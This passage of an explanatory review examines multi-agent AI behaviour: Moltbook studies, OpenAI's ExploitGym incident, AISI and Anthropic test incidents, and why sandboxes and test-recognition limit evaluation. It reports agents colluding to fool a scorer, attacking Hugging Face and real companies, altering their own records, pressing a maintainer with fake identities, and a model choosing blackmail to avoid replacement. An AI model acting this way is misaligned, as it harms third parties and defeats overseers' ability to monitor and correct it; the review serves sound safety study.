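Either way, every owner had to reconnect their agent, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention but not that the owner wrote the posts. Accounts that had posted before the shutdown would also have a long gap, which by itself makes them look irregular. The length of the shutdown is uncertain too. The times in the paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart, but Li uses 44 hours, which would fit a start on 1 February.

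Regular posting doesn't prove that an agent is acting on its own, because a person can automate a campaign. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments Li first collected, almost all on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits is evidence against this conclusion, but few people would describe the flood of comments as an agent's own idea.

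The security failures and fake screenshots are therefore better evidence of human involvement than the posting rhythms. But they do not show that agents needed people to suggest these subjects. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of Claude reliably started discussing consciousness with no human present, so some of the posts about consciousness could easily have been spontaneous.

### Did the agents influence one another?

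If the agents were forming a society, their behaviour should have changed as they interacted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, using 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments made up to 8 February. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any drift that would have happened without it.

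They first tested whether agents learned from votes. They measured how far apart posts were in meaning and divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts. In each block they found the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards its successes and away from its failures:

net progress = change in distance from the worst posts − change in distance from the best posts

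A positive result would mean the agent was adapting to what other agents liked. The results clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

The second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Measured against a random post from the same day, the later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on than the earlier posts were. The site's average subject stabilised within days, but individual agents did not tend to move towards it.

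The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The researchers conclude that the agents had no shared memory of who or what mattered on the site. But agents may not have seen the questions among the tens of thousands of posts published each day.

The tests of adaptation are more careful than the posting-rhythm method because each compares its result with what chance would produce. But an agent needs at least 20 posts for the first test and 40 for the second, while the average author in the data had written between seven and eight. The results therefore describe unusually active accounts, which may include many spammers. The study also covers less than two weeks, and some agents may have adapted even though the average did not change. *The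 Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of posts that received upvotes.

Ming Li and colleagues also assume that no humans took part. Yet the two most active commenters in their data, who together wrote about 18% of the comments, are accounts that Ning Li identified as part of the coordinated campaign. A script that posts on a person's behalf would not be expected to respond to other agents. Ming Li and colleagues also count almost 20,000 active agents on 2 February, a day when Ning Li says Moltbook was offline.

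The lack of influence, if real, contrasts with the naming game, in which whole populations came to agree on a symbol. In that game, the scaffold gave every agent a record of its recent results, and the prompt rewarded agreement. A Moltbook agent can read another agent's post and reply without storing anything, and it gains nothing by changing its mind. Contact among many agents may therefore produce shared habits only if the agents also remember what happened and have some reason to respond to it.

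### Whose idea was it?

Even a post that no human prompted may express a human's idea. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an owner describes an agent as a prophet and leaves it alone, it may post sermons at perfectly regular intervals. Ning Li's method can at best show whether a person triggered a post, not where its content came from.

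Agents also take instructions from Moltbook itself, through a checklist they regularly fetch and follow. *Form Without Function* used archived copies of these instructions to compare agents' behaviour before and after each change. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, posts fell by 48%. Other things may have changed in the same week, and the comparison covers only four days after the redesign. Still, a pattern shared by thousands of agents may come from one file they all read rather than from contact between them.

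Other studies of Moltbook also leave it uncertain whether agents or people wrote the posts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts may come from people imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts were agents, and had no comparable human forum to show which patterns were specific to agents. Ownership records help only a little, because knowing that agents share an owner does not show who chose their words. *MoltGraph* (2026) links 2,328 agents to Moltbook's creator, who made many of them to maintain and test the site.

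*Behind the Prompt* (2026), which examined 370,737 posts, argues that better classifiers or more data cannot solve this. An agent acting alone and one following an order can produce the same text, so nobody can determine a single post's origin from the post itself. Ning Li thinks the right signals can separate the two. The disagreement is partly about scale, since a signal that is wrong about many individual accounts might still reveal a trend across thousands. Such a trend would not settle whether agents invented a religion, however, because that claim depends on a few particular posts.

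Researchers can get around some of this by running their own agents on the site. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents whose instructions the researchers wrote, so the researchers knew exactly what they had suggested. They scheduled a session every 20 minutes for a week, but sometimes had to restart sessions by hand when the server or the site's limits interrupted them. Those restarts could make an agent's posting less regular even though nobody told it what to write. Agents like these could provide the check that Ning Li's method lacks.

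In a closed experiment such as Szeider's, an agent's idea could have come only from the prompt, the operator or the model's training. On Moltbook, it could also have come from the owner, the site's instructions, another agent or a stranger posting under the agent's name. This makes actions harder to attribute, and the records that could identify the source are on thousands of private computers. Open settings can have such records, as the AI Village's transcripts show, but only if someone controls all the agents.

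Even with logs, it is easy at first to miss a human's part in what agents do. On the laboratory server, two agents once seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking. When the researchers set up a similar exchange, the agents talked for about an hour, designed a system for coordinating their work and then stopped by themselves. If the first conversation had taken place on Moltbook, an outsider who saw nothing else would probably have reported that the two agents could not stop talking.

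*Behind the Prompt* asks whether platforms could solve part of the problem by requiring people to disclose their prompts. If owners were honest, this would expose many direct orders and suggestive personas. But a researcher tracing an idea to its source would also need the agent's memory files and a record of everything it had read.

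## When containment failed: the test incidents of summer 2026

Outsiders could see what agents posted on Moltbook, but rarely what had prompted it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began working together without anyone having planned it, and this time investigators could read most of their messages and reasoning. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could break into software, and intended each one to work alone. But about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic soon reported smaller incidents from their own tests.

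The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI's ExploitGym test gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to reach hidden data, called a flag, and is warned that any other approach will fail. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of them could pass only by cheating. These programs were included unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough.

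OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

The isolation between the agents failed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had found its task impossible left a request for ideas where others could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

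The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks, but they didn't submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer, the software that marks the tasks, to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Most of their joint work before the attack went into finding ways to fool this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. The agents in the AI Village made a similar mistake when they planned an event around an imaginary contact list.

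### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent found the board. It had the same impossible task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger budget, so the first agent sent it a summary of the work so far. The new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], then sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted one often split it and passed parts on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, METR found that nine had received work originating with PHASEONE[big]. But no single agent ran the group. PHASEONE[big] sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

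The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and some shared items had an "owner". In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier proposal, then took silence as consent.

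Some conventions arose more than once. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Later that day, another agent saw a mailbox and copied it. METR could distinguish invention from imitation because it had the agents' reasoning, which researchers studying Moltbook lacked.

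New habits also spread much faster among the ExploitGym agents than on Moltbook. This may be because the ExploitGym agents had similar goals and a reason to use each other's discoveries, although the models and software also differed.

### Risking a task for the group

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk ruining its own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left. One volunteer was told it could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. Another announced a dangerous test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning the group not to repeat it.

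METR sees substantial altruism in the volunteers' reasoning. But many of them thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and expected the scorer to fail them. Recruiters used this as an argument. One told a reluctant agent that the test would not lower its score and that the result "saves hundreds". An agent that still had a very large budget objected that it would be giving up its own chance, but then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

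Agents that still expected to pass could be more cautious. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its task, because it judged the risk to its result too great. The agents' everyday sharing is better evidence of altruism. They regularly posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that used the others' work without contributing. However, they gave up very little by posting a discovery.

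### Joining the attack and declining

When the attack began on 11 July, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Most agents seem to have had a more practical motive than the peer pressure that remark suggests. An automatic analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

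The 90% figure also covers only the board's members, who were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. Most of them had gone looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so the figure does not show how many ordinary agents would join an attack if invited.

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. The group's rules could therefore restrain its members as well as organise them. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

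Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, which ended the attack. By then, the agents had reached private database records and code. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents eventually also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

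### Emergent behaviour or trained habits

Nobody told the agents to set up a message board, appoint coordinators or attack a company. Boards also appeared more than once. Agents had already been using one in June, and OpenAI erased its messages on 6 July while fixing a security problem. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the tests resuming. They then started two boards five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Since groups reached the same arrangement from different starting points, the arrangement looks like an attractor.

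Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI wrote in its report, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the research model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had been improvising unauthorised boards since at least May. If the boards helped agents succeed in training, the models may already have learned the habit when the tests began. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

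OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to cooperate, so the agents' persistence and readiness to cooperate are weaker candidates for emergent behaviour. The mailboxes, the division of labour and the decision to attack Hugging Face are still good candidates, because trained habits do not rule out emergence in the group.

### Limits of the investigation

After OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it let two METR researchers and one from Redwood work at its offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the contents of the main message board. They estimate that this material covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

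OpenAI chose the period METR studied and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It acknowledges that, when negotiating the wording, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

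The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times. The order of widely separated events is probably reliable, but claims about which of two agents did something first are less reliable.

The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to sort and summarise most of it. The model made mistakes that they missed for some time, and its summaries tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they described. METR warns that this may have made the agents seem better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. The counts of agents and messages depend less on the model's interpretation than the descriptions of motives do.

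METR found that agents had also altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out changes they had missed.

### The UK test with internet access

Later that month, AISI ran a hacking exercise to find out what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It therefore deliberately gave the agents internet access and ran them without the developers' filters. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

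In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm but admits that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped some of the attempts.

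Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts may overstate the difference in risk between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A single agent's actions could therefore have made similar actions more likely in later runs. Separate agents also found a way to help one another at OpenAI, on a larger scale.

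AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, however, agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

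| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that it was real and stopped |

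OpenAI had a similar case with the same partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, broke into a website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

Anthropic's search missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January, and nobody had noticed for about seven months. Before this case was known, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking about three months to notice the others. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

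### Misconfiguration or capable agents

Human error played a part in all of these incidents. OpenAI gave agents tasks that could not be solved, AISI had no monitoring designed for its test, and Anthropic did not check that its tests were offline. In its July report, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Claude had reason to think the targets were simulated, and it had been instructed to attack as part of a hacking exercise. On this view, better engineering would solve most of the problem. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly sealed.

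The other view is that such errors are old but have become more harmful because agents can now do so much with them. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also treats the set-up as only part of the cause, and describes the company's models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

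Anthropic's later assessment, which revised its July conclusion, provides some of the best evidence for the second view. The company's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

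In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. But in most of the repeated runs using the same method, that model carried on attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated test with a similar fault and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All the models faced the same fault, so it alone cannot explain the difference. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so their rates on the real internet could be lower.

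Training is a likely source of such differences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies, while the same model before this training did not go nearly as far. This shows that training can make a model react much more dangerously to the same faulty test, but it does not prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents.

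Each view is right about part of the cause. In Anthropic's case, an error made the incidents possible, and the models' behaviour determined how much damage followed. The six runs in its first report were only about one in every 23,500, but one of them put malicious code on 15 real systems. Developers run so many tests that even very rare errors will sometimes coincide with a model that exploits them.

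### Changes to testing

By 31 August, Anthropic had paused its cyber tests, added protections and resumed testing. A monitor now watches its internal cyber tests as they run. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

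It also asked outside testers of its unreleased models to follow new rules. They should keep tests offline by default, verify that each test is offline before it starts, and confirm that every task can be solved. Prompts should state what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no access exists. This addresses a weakness in the July incidents, when a false claim that it had no internet access gave Claude a reason to doubt that real systems were real.

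AISI announced similar measures, including tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. These controls could make its exercises less realistic, and AISI says it wants to keep them as realistic as it can. It also began auditing its past tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's plans under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

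Solvable tasks would remove one strong incentive to cheat, but AISI's results suggest that some agents would still go beyond their instructions. Monitoring is meant to catch such agents, and Anthropic tested its monitors on the July incidents. The new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But a separate set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

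## Why a closed environment can miss open-ended behaviour

Better containment would have prevented much of the harm in the summer's incidents, but it would not show how agents behave outside a test. Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can miss behaviour that takes a long time to appear, happens rarely, or needs a larger and more varied population. Agents may also behave differently because they recognise the test. Some researchers argue that tests of very capable agents will be either dangerous or uninformative.

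### Behaviour that appears only later

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The products, which they call artifacts, can be game strategies, research papers or, for an agent, the days of its log. The observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts is E[ℓ(t, T)]. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

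Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that some later artifact will always be harder to predict from what the observer knows now. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns everything that can be learned about the noise. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

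Suppose the error is 1 − t/T, which meets both conditions. After watching an agent for 10 days, the observer has an error of 0.5 for day 20 and 0.9 for day 100. After 50 days, the error for day 100 falls to 0.5. But whichever future day the observer picks, a later one is harder to predict. Someone who stops watching on day 10 therefore can't name a day after which the agent's behaviour stops getting harder to predict, and neither can someone who watches until day 1,000. The errors in this example never exceed 1, but the observer would have to know the formula to be sure of that, and can't prove from a finite log that the formula will continue to hold.

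The definition covers surprise, not harm. An agent that kept inventing new styles of music could be open-ended and harmless. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a call for safety work before anyone deploys open-ended agents, add a measure of harm. They write R_t(A) for the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A, and ε for the most harm that is acceptable. A safety certificate issued at time t fails if, for some t < t′ < t*:

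R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε, but R_t(A_t*) > ε

An earlier artifact passes but a later one does not. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a similar condition for alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. An open-ended agent may become harmful, but the definition of open-endedness does not imply that it will.

Two reported cases involving OpenClaw agents show behaviour that a closed environment could miss. In one, a user had told an agent to ask before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened its history and dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. A test with a small inbox would not have filled the memory, so the agent could have passed every time. In the other case, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to the file describing its own character. Nobody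 noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

One reply is that real systems run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues distinguish infinite open-endedness from finite open-endedness, which lasts only for a limited time. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They also argue that today's language models are not open-ended by themselves, because developers train them on a fixed body of data that an observer could in principle learn. Nachkov and colleagues write that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because every system has limits set by its design and surroundings. Their own agent kept returning to programming exercises, and Gemini's thousands of poems in the AI Village would not surprise an observer for long either.

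This reply offers limited reassurance about sandboxes. AdA's progress levelled off partly because its world was not rich enough, and with more tasks it learned to handle a wider range of situations. When an agent stops producing anything new in a sandbox, the limit may therefore be in the sandbox rather than the agent. Hughes and colleagues also accept that the text in a model's prompt weakens their argument about fixed training data. An agent that reads the web and its own notes keeps receiving text that was not in its training data.

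Even a very long run in a closed environment can leave large gaps in what an agent learns. Some programs learn the board game Go by playing against themselves and become better than any human. Researchers later searched for weaknesses in such programs and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The rules of Go never change and the programs had played a huge number of games, but self-play had not prepared them for those strategies.

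Operators can avoid part of the problem by limiting how long an agent runs. If they tested an agent for 15 days, they can stop each copy after 15 days and restart it from the state in which the test began. The agent loses what it learned, but it doesn't run long enough to develop behaviour that appears only on day 40. This works only if the conditions of use match those of the test. For agents that must keep running, Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation. If such an agent is open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, continued observation will improve predictions of its behaviour but never make them complete.

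### What a clean record can rule out

Some behaviour could appear on the first day but does so in very few runs. Suppose it occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, researchers usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

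If a behaviour appears in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, n runs without the behaviour would occur less than 5% of the time. When n is large, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No agent asked for more capabilities in Szeider's 18 task-free runs, but p for 18 runs is about 0.153, so the true rate could still be about 15%.

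| Runs without the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 15% applies to the average across Szeider's six models. He ran each model only three times, so any one of them could ask for more capabilities in up to 63% of its runs. The ten cycles within a run are not separate runs, because each cycle starts from the notes left by the one before. For the same reason, one long run cannot replace many runs. If only one simulated town is observed and it has no crime, crime could still occur in up to 95% of such towns.

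Behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still matter once many agents are in use. Behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 tests. In 100,000 runs, it would occur about 100 times.

The bound also holds only for the setting the researchers sampled. If agents are tested without a network connection, even a million runs cannot show what they do with one, because repeating an experiment only narrows the estimate for that experiment.

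However, a sandbox is the cheapest place to do thousands of runs, and researchers need not wait for rare behaviour to occur by chance. They can create the conditions that seem likely to produce it. Claude's break-ins were very rare across all of Anthropic's tests, but Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most runs once Anthropic had rebuilt a similar fault in a simulation. The rates differ so much because the overall rate has two factors:

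overall rate = how often the conditions arise × how often the behaviour then follows

A sandbox can measure the second factor well. The first depends on the outside world, and researchers may not know it. They also have to think of the right conditions to test, which in Anthropic's case included an unplanned misunderstanding with a contractor. Sheth and colleagues suggest having language models generate hostile situations for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. This could cover conditions that human testers would miss, though the models may have blind spots too.

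### More agents, and different ones

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test formed 719,400. The test had 120 times as many agents as the group of ten, but about 16,000 times as many pairs. Many pairs may never exchange a message, but on a shared board any agent can take up an idea from any other. Some behaviour also depends on two particular agents meeting, as when the founder of OpenAI's message board met PHASEONE[big], and a small group might not have contained both.

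The number of possible mixtures also grows quickly with the number of agents and models. If each of ten agents can run on one of four models, there are 286 ways to divide the agents among the models. Emergence World's first series covered five of them. If it also matters which model has which role, there are 4^10 combinations, or just over a million. Akkil and colleagues argue that researchers should assess the safety of the whole system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them, not just each model alone. This is sensible, but a developer usually can't know which other agents its own agents will meet.

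Sheth and colleagues warn that agents with harmless individual incentives may still produce a harmful outcome as a group. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse. The suspected cause is automated trading programs that reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Although these programs were far simpler than language model agents, testing each one alone would probably not have revealed the danger, because it came from their interactions.

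Real populations also include people, whose odder requests Vending-Bench's formula for customers could not imitate.

Still, many group effects do not need a large population. Thirty Minecraft agents were enough to produce a division of labour. Researchers can run the same society with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and see whether the result changes with size. A result that stays the same is more likely to hold for 10,000 agents, although some systems change abruptly once they pass a certain size. Major developers can also now afford large populations, as OpenAI showed when it launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test.

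Researchers can also choose who the agents interact with. On the Emergence World platform, they can add one malicious agent to a town to see how far its influence spreads and whether the other agents recover. Human strangers are harder to reproduce. Volunteers in a sandbox are more inventive than a formula that simulates people, but they know they are in an experiment and usually have no reason to do real harm.

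### Agents that recognise a test

Systems much simpler than language models can behave differently under test. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe a case from Avida, a program in which small pieces of self-copying code evolve. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop these digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

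Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main population. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, which let some of them pass by luck.

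The organisms had no beliefs or plans. Ofria's test removed those that copied themselves quickly under test conditions, which favoured any that did so only outside the test. Training a language model on its behaviour in recognisable tests could have a similar effect, even if nobody intended it and the model never reasoned about being tested.

Language models can also estimate whether something is a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

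Li, Ochwang'i and their team then tested 12 models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the study each outscored the same company's other models. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions were different.

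Every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a real transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Some apparent differences in recognition may therefore be reactions to writing style.

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the motive was to get a practical task done, but it usually classed the same transcripts as tests when asked where they came from. A model may identify a task as coming from a benchmark and still treat it as ordinary work.

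These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. The method also assumes that the models' answers are honest, which Li and colleagues did not test. Unprompted remarks about being tested are another source of evidence. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting remarks gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests.

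### Does recognition change what agents do?

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a role at a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic told the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

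This large difference is a correlation. The model chose which statement to make, so something else could have influenced both the statement and the action. In some runs, for example, it may have reasoned more carefully, which made it more likely both to notice that the story was contrived and to reject blackmail. The result does not show that convincing the model that a test was real would raise its blackmail rate from 6.5% to 55.1%.

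To find the effect of the belief itself, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. One method is steering, in which they strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026, including work by Hua and colleagues and by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which steering changed safety-related behaviour. This is causal evidence that the pattern affects behaviour, but it doesn't quite prove that the belief does, because the same pattern may also carry other information.

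Researchers can also change what the agent sees. In Anthropic's reruns, signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5 unless they were unambiguous. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, a sentence about a simulation game seemed to reduce attacks by GPT-4o but not by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect of recognising a test therefore seems to depend on the model and the situation.

A model in a sandbox may behave well because it expects someone to judge it, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as some agents in the simulated vending business seemed to reason. A sandbox can therefore exaggerate bad behaviour as well as hide it.

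Testers can catch an agent that sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose an agent always misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, but mistakes one test in ten for real use. By the same formula as before, 29 independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In practice the tests would have to differ, because an agent that recognises one task from a benchmark will probably recognise the rest.

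Making tests more realistic should also help, but it is difficult. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's influence remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend starting with real conversations from the same family of models, which a developer may not have for an unreleased model.

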